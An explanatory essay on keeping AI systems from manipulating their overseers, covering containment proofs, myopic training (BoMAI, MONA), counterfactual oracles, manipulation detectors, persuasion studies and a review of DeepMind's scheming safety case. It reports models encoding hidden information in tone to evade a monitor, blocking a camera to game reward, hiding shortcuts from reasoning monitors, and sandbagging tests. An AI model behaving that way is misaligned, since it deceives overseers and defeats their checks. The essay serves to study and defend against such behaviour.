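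### What the undecidability theorem rules out

If a program could check the AI itself, people wouldn't need to check each answer. But Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no checker can correctly judge, for every program, whether it will do harm. A program can run any computation and then do harm if the computation finishes, so a checker that always judged such programs correctly would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Running the computation and waiting doesn't settle the question either, because a computation still running after a year might finish the next day or never.

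Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that such a system must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that containment is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm can solve every case. They write that in practice people would have to accept some rate of error, however small.

The theorem means that every checker fails on some program, but not that some program defeats every checker. The paper's busy beaver example illustrates the difference. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols of any program its size that eventually stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size, and when the paper appeared, nobody knew whether the best known five-state program was one. About 40 others still looked as if they would run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration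 settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof by studying particular programs, although the general problem remains unsolvable.

A designer can choose a program that is easy to reason about. For example, a program that has to stop after a million steps is certain to finish. Even if a superintelligence has to be too general for this, as Alfonseca and colleagues believe, the designer may not have to verify the AI. Its container can include a small, simple program that passes the engineer a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and discards everything else. The designer can prove that this filter works as intended without knowing anything about the AI, although the hardware still has to block every other route out of the container.

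A checker can also be cautious, approving only the programs it can prove harmless and rejecting all the rest, including many harmless ones. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a checker that gives the right answer every time. Alfonseca and colleagues define a system as containable only if a control strategy blocks it when it would do harm and "allows it otherwise". A cautious checker fails the second half of this definition, but it still protects people. The drawback is lost usefulness, since a checker could be perfectly safe by rejecting every program.

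Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* reads the theorem more broadly, as one of several proofs that people cannot completely control a superintelligence. This definition of complete control includes being able to predict everything the AI will do. Containment doesn't require such predictions, just as a prison wall works without anyone predicting where the prisoners will walk. Haider recommends imperfect safeguards that reduce the risk to a manageable level, which is also what most proponents of containment want.

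Nobody has defined manipulation precisely enough for a program to test for it, which is a more basic problem for a practical checker than undecidability. The theorem assumes that such a definition of harm already exists. Designers can write one for a property such as "the output is a number from 1 to 1,000", but manipulation depends on how the engineer reasons about the number after reading it.

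## Removing the reason to manipulate

A designer who cannot define manipulation well enough to block it may still be able to set up training so that the AI gains nothing from it. The AI could then know a great deal about the engineer and use that knowledge only to write clearer reports. This would keep much of the usefulness that is lost when designers withhold models of humans from the AI. But the safety case would depend on what the AI is trying to achieve, which is harder to check than a fixed list of permitted answers.

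### Counting only the current round

Suppose the reactor AI submits two reports a week apart, and each earns a score. An honest report earns 0.8. The AI could instead use part of the first report to mislead the engineer into dropping a safety check. The first report would then score slightly lower, but the second would score much higher without the check.

| Strategy | First report | Second report | Total |
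|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Manipulation | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

If training adds up the two scores, manipulation scores higher than honesty, 2.0 to 1.6. Myopic training rewards each report only for its own score, so next week's gain doesn't count and honesty scores higher, 0.8 to 0.7.

Giving the future less weight may not be enough. Developers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor d between 0 and 1. Honesty then yields 0.8 + 0.8d and manipulation yields 0.7 + 1.3d, so manipulation wins whenever d is above 0.2. A system that valued next week's score at a quarter of this week's would still mislead the engineer. A larger gain next week would lower the threshold further, so a designer who can't predict the gain needs to cut off future rewards completely.

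Myopic training also does nothing to prevent manipulation that is rewarded immediately. If misleading the engineer raised the first report's score from 0.8 to 0.9, a myopic system would do it, much as chatbots trained on users' ratings learned to tell people what they wanted to hear.

### A myopic agent in a sealed room

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes the most fully worked-out myopic agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these exchanges. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining exchanges earn nothing. BoMAI chooses its actions only to increase its reward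 in the current episode.

As long as the room is properly sealed, BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then, the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode. Money or political power, which would help almost any other agent, would therefore come too late to increase BoMAI's reward for that episode. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues call it "unambitious" and present it as an exception to instrumental convergence.

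However, the agent also has to believe that outside events can't affect its reward. BoMAI learns about the world by comparing hypotheses with its experience. One hypothesis is that its reward is the number the operator types, and another is that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, which somebody could change later. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. But an agent that believed the second would have a reason to trick the operator into setting off outside events that would eventually alter the memory.

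Cohen and colleagues try to exclude such hypotheses by penalising every hypothesis for the memory it needs to simulate an episode. A hypothesis can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens, then working out what happened there. It can't do this if outside events affect the current rewards. The safety theorem therefore assumes that any sufficiently accurate dangerous hypothesis needs more memory than a true description of the agent's situation.

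Given this assumption, they prove that BoMAI will eventually settle on harmless hypotheses and keep to them, with a probability that approaches 1 as the memory penalty becomes more severe. They also prove that, in the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes, but less and less often.

The theorem doesn't establish how long this will take, or that BoMAI is safe in the meantime. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, before it can model the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans there, but they haven't proved this. Their evidence for the memory assumption is also preliminary. They compared ten simulated tasks and found that larger ones tended to need larger neural networks. BoMAI requires far too much computation for any real computer to run, because it has to consider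 an enormous number of hypotheses about the whole world.

The more serious gap for oversight is that BoMAI still has a reason to manipulate the operator in the room. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it gains by giving convincing answers, and by being correct only as far as the operator can recognise it. They don't consider this dangerous, because people who discover a faulty answer can adjust the system and try again, perhaps by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its own proposal. This seems reasonable for a mathematics question, but an engineer might build a cooling system from a convincing but faulty design before anyone noticed the fault. BoMAI would have had no reason to prevent the resulting accident, even though it wasn't trying to cause one.

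### Letting the overseer look ahead

A purely myopic system doesn't prepare for later steps. For example, it won't recalibrate a sensor if doing so earns little today, even if it would prevent errors next month. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes that a person supply the missing foresight. The reward for each step is its immediate result plus the overseer's estimate of how much it will help later, and training considers only that one step.

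Suppose recalibrating the sensor earns 0.2 for its immediate result. The engineer expects it to prevent errors and adds 0.7, for a total of 0.9, so the AI prefers it to a step worth 0.8. In the two-report example, the AI would gain from attacking the safety check only if the engineer already thought dropping the check was a good idea. The engineer doesn't have to detect the plan, because a plan whose benefit the engineer can't see earns no extra approval.

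Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, using the same feedback for both.

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but very simple tests, and bad programs that passed them | Lower measured scores but better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that secretly conveyed the nationality | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
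| Push one of two boxes into a hole in front of a camera | An agent that blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes for extra reward | An agent that pushed in one box |

The loan task most closely resembles evading an overseer. The researchers invented the applications so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the language model learned to convey it through tone. In one example, the summary described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, even though the teacher had only $355 left each year after expenses. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary stressed how little money was left. The model then used the tone to make its decision, although nobody had suggested such a code.

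The hidden code returned when the researchers changed how they estimated a summary's future usefulness. They had a fixed copy of the decision-maker use the summary and rewarded the summariser based on the result, instead of asking another model to predict how useful the summary would be. The summariser learned to influence this copy through tone. An engineer using MONA therefore has to judge a step before seeing what it leads to, even though results would normally be the best evidence.

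This also limits what a MONA system can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Because Go has an exact measure of success, MONA would only have made AlphaGo worse. The measure in the programming task was flawed, and MONA produced better programs by ignoring part of it. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose plans people may be unable to understand. They do not recommend it for today's systems and prefer better monitoring for those.

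The quality of the overseer's foresight matters too. In the box-pushing task, the researchers added random errors to the overseer's estimates, and the agent then had to plan several steps ahead to perform well. When it planned too far ahead, it started blocking the camera again. Even with large errors, they found a planning distance at which the agent did the task properly, but a designer working on a real reactor might not know how far ahead the agent could safely plan.

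Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA system has no incentive to control rewards after the current step, but still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for that step. They recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. For the reactor AI, that might mean rating each change to the pipework separately instead of rating a 300-page design. People would then have to make many more judgements during training, or develop a reliable way to delegate them.

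### Ignoring one route to reward

Myopic training discards all later benefits, including harmless ones. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes discarding only the benefits an AI gains by changing something its designers want it to leave alone. The paper calls this the "delicate" part of the world. Its desired state is hard to specify, and deliberate influence could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are one example, and an engineer's standards for approving a design could be another.

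In one example of the method, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can clear it only by pushing them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them. Under a path-specific objective, training calculates the reward as if the person had stayed on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way round. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, and the objective gives it no reason to help them out of the river.

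The same method applies to the two reports. Training would score the second report as if the engineer still performed the safety check. Misleading the engineer would then earn 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5, less than the 1.6 for honesty. Unlike a myopic system, the AI would still get credit for next month's benefits from recalibrating a sensor.

To calculate such a score, developers have to know what the engineer's standards would have been if the AI had acted differently. Experiments generally can't reveal this beyond a single step, so developers need a simulation or extra assumptions. The simplest solution is to keep using the engineer's original standards. A more accurate one is to predict how those standards would have changed anyway, which requires a model of the human in the training software, though not necessarily in the AI.

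An AI can also change people without any incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommendation system, in which users became more interested in whatever articles they saw. The method slowed this change but did not stop it, and did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some change. Similarly, the reactor AI might submit a hundred good designs in a row, and the engineer might read the next one less carefully. This would weaken the review even if the AI had no incentive to weaken it.

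### Predictions that nobody reads

A forecast can affect the event it predicts. If the reactor AI warns that a pump will fail on Thursday, the engineer will replace the pump and the forecast will be wrong. An AI rewarded for accuracy would score higher by predicting something that its own forecast helps bring about. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle with enough freedom in its wording might choose such self-fulfilling prophecies. But people who ask about future dangers usually want warnings that help them prevent those dangers.

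Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", which earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. It works as follows:

1. People ask a question that an automatic system can check later, such as what the core temperature will be on Friday.
2. The oracle answers, and a random process decides whether to hide the answer.
3. Usually the answer stays visible. The oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read it.
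4. Occasionally the process hides the answer from everyone. The automatic system waits for the actual result and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

The oracle can't gain from influencing readers, because an answer that anyone reads earns no reward. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer. For example, if the reward is −(F − o)², where F is the actual temperature and o is the forecast, the best forecast is the mean temperature expected if nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing which events can affect the oracle's reward. The engineer would therefore get a useful warning that the pump will fail on Thursday if nobody intervenes.

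Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 invented companies, whose profits would range from 0 to 25 if nobody saw a forecast. When people did see one, the actual profit became 70% of this undisturbed profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. Their small neural network learned to predict the undisturbed profits almost perfectly, so actual profits after publication were about 30% higher than its forecasts.

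An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have scored best by predicting 10.5 for this company instead, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would have been exactly right, but only because publishing it raised the profit by 75%. Accuracy alone therefore can't show that an oracle isn't steering the people it informs.

The protection restricts what people can ask. If the process hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets feedback on only 1% of its answers. The oracle can predict whether a medical treatment works only if people test the treatment when they don't see the answer. When the process hides an answer, people also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which they read the second one's answer. The automatic system also has to be impossible to manipulate, which is more plausible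 for a system that reads a thermometer than for one that judges the quality of a reactor design.

### Predictors without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues designed the Scientist AI, the goal-free estimator of probabilities, in two parts. One develops theories to explain the available data, and the other uses these theories to answer questions. The system could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, so that software could block it if the risk was too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

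Even a system with no goals can influence people through its answers. Suppose the plant's staff ask how likely they are to evacuate today. If the answer is 1%, they feel safe and stay, but if it is 99%, they get frightened and leave. Either answer would prove accurate, so instructing the system to be accurate doesn't determine which one it should give. Designers can avoid this problem by asking for the probability in a world where nobody hears the answer, as with the counterfactual oracle. But they have to build that condition into the question, because it doesn't follow from the system's lack of goals.

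Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, examine a related approach that treats large language models as predictors. They hope that a model can learn to pursue accurate prediction more reliably than other aims because prediction is a simple objective. Their predictor is also myopic, meaning that it never makes one prediction to make later ones easier.

Hubinger and colleagues still see serious dangers. A system trained to predict what a security camera will show may predict an image of a diamond in its vault, even though a thief has taken the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera. The prediction is correct but misleading. A predictor might also imitate another AI without its users realising. If an engineer asks for a report from a future in which manipulative AI systems write most reports, the most accurate prediction may be a manipulative report,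 which could mislead the engineer even though the predictor was not trying to. Hubinger and colleagues suggest phrasing requests so that the model predicts what trustworthy people would write instead.

### Penalising manipulative thoughts

Developers could also try to make manipulation unrewarding by training a detector to recognise when an AI is manipulating someone or planning to. Whenever the detector responded, the AI would drop that line of thought and learn to avoid similar ones. The AI would keep its knowledge of people. Developers can probably build a detector that works most of the time, but they may never build one that always works. They would also have to keep the AI from tampering with the detector, perhaps by adding a second one to detect tampering.

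Training an AI against an imperfect detector can make manipulation harder to see. Suppose 90 of every 100 manipulative plans are obvious, the other 10 are disguised, and the detector catches only the obvious ones. If training eliminates those 90, the detector will find no manipulation, but the disguised plans will still earn rewards, so the AI may produce more of them. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

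Google saw something similar by accident in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

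If the number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, there were about 1,260 by the end for every 1,000 at the start. The number taken silently would have grown from 112 to about 459, while the number mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. An overseer who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop.

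This result fits Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction that training against the bad reasoning developers can detect will leave the bad reasoning they miss. It doesn't show that the model understood who was watching or deliberately hid its thoughts, as in the more advanced stage he described. At the end, most of the shortcuts were still visible in the model's reasoning. The result comes from one small run, separate from Google's released models, and taking shortcuts in a task is different from manipulating a person.

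Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Avoiding that penalty preserves useful evidence, but the evidence may still be incomplete, because a model can learn to hide information even when nobody penalises it for being open. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned rewards for mentioning nationality. The model still hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. The researchers think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before training began.

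Developers could use a detector only as an alarm that prompts people to investigate. But if they respond to each alarm by retraining the AI until the alarm stops, they are still selecting for plans that the detector misses, though more slowly.

### Combining incentives with limits on ability

Designers can change an AI's incentives instead of limiting its abilities when the AI needs to understand people to do its job and people can judge each of its steps well. A tutoring system, for example, has to know what a student misunderstands. If an experienced teacher can tell whether each explanation is accurate and useful, the designer can leave that knowledge in place and train the system with MONA.

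Removing the incentive to manipulate can also help a limit on an agent's abilities last. An agent that gains nothing by influencing people has no reason to relearn a manipulation skill that its designers removed, although it may still pick up some of that skill while learning other things.

In other cases, changing the AI's incentives works only if its actions are also limited. BoMAI needs a sealed room, because otherwise it could use the outside world to affect its rewards before the episode ended. It also remembers earlier episodes, so it can get steadily better at convincing its operators even though it isn't designed to pursue rewards in later episodes. To address this, a designer could let it choose only from a short list of answers, or give it tasks that reveal little about people.

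Limits on an AI's output can in turn depend on its incentives. Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that can choose only from a list of safe answers, and they stress that it must maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Two oracles that each send five bits could create the same danger by jointly composing a ten-bit message.

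All of these designs also assume that an AI ends up wanting what its training rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues warn that MONA removes only the incentives that come from reinforcement learning. A language model might already have learned from human writing to plan ahead and manipulate people, and myopic training might not remove that tendency. If the reactor AI manipulated the engineer because of such a tendency, the engineer could not rely on a proof that its training never rewarded manipulation, even though the proof would still be correct.

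## Testing whether the ability is present

Whichever limits a designer chooses, someone has to test them. For the reactor AI, a tester would want to know how often it tries to manipulate the engineer, how often it succeeds, and how well it can predict that engineer. Researchers have measured attempts and successes in large experiments, mostly with members of the public. They know much less about how well a model can learn the habits of one trained overseer.

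### Attempts and successes

The most complete measurements come from Akbulut and colleagues, who ran nine studies with 10,101 crowd workers, covering three subjects in each of Britain, the United States and India. Participants judged a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two invented health supplements. They rated their opinion from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then rated it again.

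About a third of the participants learned by turning over cards with one-sided arguments. The others chatted for at least five rounds with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics on half of these people. With the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

Participants could then act on their opinion. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and they could give up or risk part of their bonus to support a campaign, invest in a fund or try a supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the campaigns and products were fictitious.

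Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. In the finance studies, among people who initially preferred the other fund, 35% of card readers switched (odds of 0.54), compared with 65% of those who talked to the model with manipulative instructions (odds of 1.87). The odds ratio is 1.87 ÷ 0.54, or about 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards. In each cell below, the first figure is for the model with manipulative instructions and the second is for the model with only a covert goal.

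| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief became much stronger | 1.46, 1.39 | 4.76, 3.53 | 1.04, 0.73 |
| Belief switched sides | 2.10, 1.83 | 3.44, 3.05 | 1.42, 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34, 1.25 | 1.20, 1.16 | 1.07, 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25, 1.25 | 1.52, 1.38 | 1.16, 1.02 |

Given their margins of error, 13 of the 24 ratios are clearly above 1 and one is clearly below it. In the health studies, the model with only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's beliefs. This may be partly because the health cards looked like customer reviews and were unusually convincing, and partly because participants found the model repetitive on this subject. Results also varied by country, with India differing from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A tester therefore can't assume that a model that fails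 to influence people about supplements will fail to influence engineers about valves.

To measure attempts at manipulation, the researchers had another AI model search the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the model with only a covert goal, which had not been asked to use these tactics.

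More frequent attempts at manipulation did not consistently bring more success. In the policy studies, the instructed model used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the other version, but the two did not differ detectably on any of the four outcomes. People's views changed less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to fear or guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

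The cue counts are also uncertain. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% on a set of mostly borderline cases. Replacing people with simulated participants roughly doubled the share of replies with cues, to 64.5% and 22.3%, so a developer who tests only on simulated engineers may get a poor estimate of what a model does with real ones.

The measure of success is too broad for oversight because it counts every change of mind, including changes caused by honest evidence. The participants were also crowd workers, not trained overseers. An engineer overseeing an AI knows the subject and has a duty to look for faults, which should make manipulation harder. But the participants had a single conversation, whereas the engineer may deal with the same AI every day for a year and come to trust it. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

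### Models against professional persuaders

Testers also need to know how persuasive a model could be made, because one that seems harmless when released may quickly become more persuasive with a little extra work. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

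A model told to supply plenty of facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Training also increased persuasion. The researchers built a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind, generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. The reactor AI would be doing nearly the same thing if it chose among descriptions of a design by their predicted chance of approval.

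Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. When the models were given a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, or had been trained on such details, persuasion rose by an average of 0.43 points and never by more than 1. Hiding personal details about the engineer may therefore not make the AI much less persuasive. However, a year of someone's decisions reveals much more about them than a short questionnaire does, so personalisation might matter more at the plant.

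The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This matters for an overseer because people seem to be bad at noticing false claims. In a later set of experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Those experiments also compared AI with people who persuade for money or prizes. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had earlier found that chatbots shifted opinion on immigration by 0.203 scale points and a human advocate by 0.135. However, the advocate appeared only in a video of up to a minute, while the chatbots could answer questions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), both the AI and the human persuaders held text conversations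 of about 14 minutes.

Randomly chosen crowd workers shifted opinions by 4.7 points more than a neutral chat did, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament by 7.2 and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000. AI beat each group by 4.6 to 8.2 points. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, they shifted opinions by 9.7 points, still 4.1 less than the AI. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

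The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second. Limited to about 55 words every 92 seconds, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This is some of the best evidence that a narrower channel reduces influence, although an AI that matches a champion debater is still persuasive.

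AI also changed what people did with real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for this charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about elections but less so about approvals, because an engineer only needs to stay persuaded until they sign the form.

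In these experiments the AI argued openly for a position, so they measure persuasion in general and not manipulation in particular. Knowing more about a topic seemed to reduce the AI's lead over human persuaders slightly, from 7.0 points among less-informed participants to 5.4 among better-informed ones. An engineer's expertise probably would not remove the effect completely.

### Tracking what people believe

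A model can persuade strangers by producing many facts, without a detailed idea of what they are thinking, but hiding a weak valve from a particular engineer is easier if it knows what the engineer has seen. Psychologists measure this kind of skill by asking about nested beliefs. A first-order question is "Where does the engineer think the spare valve is?" A second-order question is "Where does the engineer think the technician thinks it is?", and each further order adds another person.

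*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that many such questions are easier than they look. If four people watch someone move the valve and see each other watching, all four beliefs are the same and the answer is the valve's location. In one widely used test, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions depended on four separate events. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions in which every layer depends on a different event, and asked several recent models to answer them directly.

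| Model | 1st order | 2nd order | 3rd order | 4th order | 5th order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

These scores are less reassuring than they seem. People in a small pilot answered only 33.3% of the questions correctly overall, although they could not reread the stories. An AI also rarely needs fourth-order reasoning to mislead someone. For example, judging whether the engineer has noticed the weak valve takes first-order reasoning, and judging whether the engineer thinks the AI has noticed it takes second-order reasoning.

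A model may also do much better with tools. You et al. had models convert each story into a list of who saw what, then used an ordinary program to look up the answer. On fifth-order questions, GPT-6 Sol scored 90% this way, compared with 44% when it reasoned step by step. An agent that can write its own programs could do something similar, so testing only the bare model may miss an ability the complete system has.

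On simple problems, models can already be less biased than people. Someone who knows where an object is tends to overestimate the chance that an uninformed person will look there. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 showed no such bias and gave almost 100% probability to the place where the person would mistakenly look.

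Answering questions about people's beliefs is different from changing those beliefs. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked six models to give characters in a simulated building particular true or false beliefs. The models could not talk to the characters, so they had to move objects and send characters in or out of rooms to control which events each one saw. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants, though its results depended more on the setting than theirs did.

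All the models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about a sixth as high when the task involved a false belief. Most of the newer models also did worse when they had to act than when they only had to answer questions about the same situations, but GPT-5 did about equally well at both. The characters never grew suspicious, so the task was easier than deceiving an engineer would be. Still, the reactor AI could use a similar method, since it may decide which sensor readings the engineer sees first.

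None of these tests involve a specific overseer. A tester at the plant could withhold some of the engineer's recent decisions from the AI and ask it to predict them. If the engineer approves 90% of reports, always guessing "approved" is right 90% of the time, so only a higher score would be evidence of predictive ability. The tester could then compare the AI with a copy that has never seen this engineer's work. If the copy scores 91% and the AI scores 96%, the AI has learned something about this particular engineer.

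### Three hundred failures

Suppose a tester gives the reactor AI 300 chances to get a flawed design past an engineer, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% for p = 1%. A system with a success rate above 1% would therefore fail all 300 trials less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 1%. A quick approximation of this bound is 3 divided by the number of trials.

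A rate of one per cent may be too high, since an engineer who reads 5,000 reports a year could approve 50 manipulated ones. The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use and the system tries to manipulate. If it made a serious attempt in only 30 of the 300 trials, the upper bound for each attempt would be about 9.5%. If it made no serious attempts, the trials would provide no evidence about its ability.

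Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so testers often can't tell which of these has happened. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Models have also sometimes secretly underperformed.

The number of people tested also matters. Suppose 2% of engineers are easy to manipulate, the same share as the gullible users that chatbots learned to target in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. If a tester runs 300 trials by giving 30 engineers ten each, there is a 55% chance that none of the engineers is easy to manipulate. Giving 300 engineers one trial each lowers that chance to about 0.2%.

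A record of 300 failures is also unrealistic, because engineers sometimes approve flawed designs without any help from an AI. The tester has to compare the AI's reports with neutral descriptions of equally flawed designs. If engineers miss 10% of the flaws in neutral descriptions, the tester needs about 690 flawed designs in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. Detecting a rise half as large would take several times as many.

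### Google DeepMind's inability argument

Developers have begun to use test results like these in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, concluding that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend.

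The argument is that an AI could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and the circumstances in which it is running. Lacking either ability would therefore be enough to rule out such harm. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both.

The required level of stealth comes from the safety case's assumption that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies. An AI under comparable supervision would therefore have to be as stealthy as those employees to commit sabotage.

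Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining this argument with methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they praised the argument's clear structure and the decision to publish it, but judged it inadequate for a decision to deploy a system that could do great harm. They also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for such a decision or regarded it only as research.

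They called the assumption about employees an intuitive analogy and found little evidence for it. An AI can work faster than any employee and produce more than people can review, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once. Overseers also get tired, trust machines too readily and may themselves be manipulated. Manipulation is especially damaging to the argument, because an AI that is bad at hiding its actions might still be good at getting people to approve them. It could then do harm without the stealth that the argument treats as necessary.

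The reviewers also offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing losses they put at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software error. Nobody had to hide anything in either case. These examples are imperfect objections because both were accidents, whereas the safety case is about an AI that pursues its own aims, and because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that one bad change can get through ordinary controls and do enormous damage before anyone reacts.

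Other objections concern the tests. The reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment. The developers had not proved that the model was trying its best. They also had not specified whether the argument covered only the language model or also the tools, memory and other software around it. The results of You and colleagues suggest that such software can matter a lot, since a simple program doubled GPT-6 Sol's score on the hardest questions.

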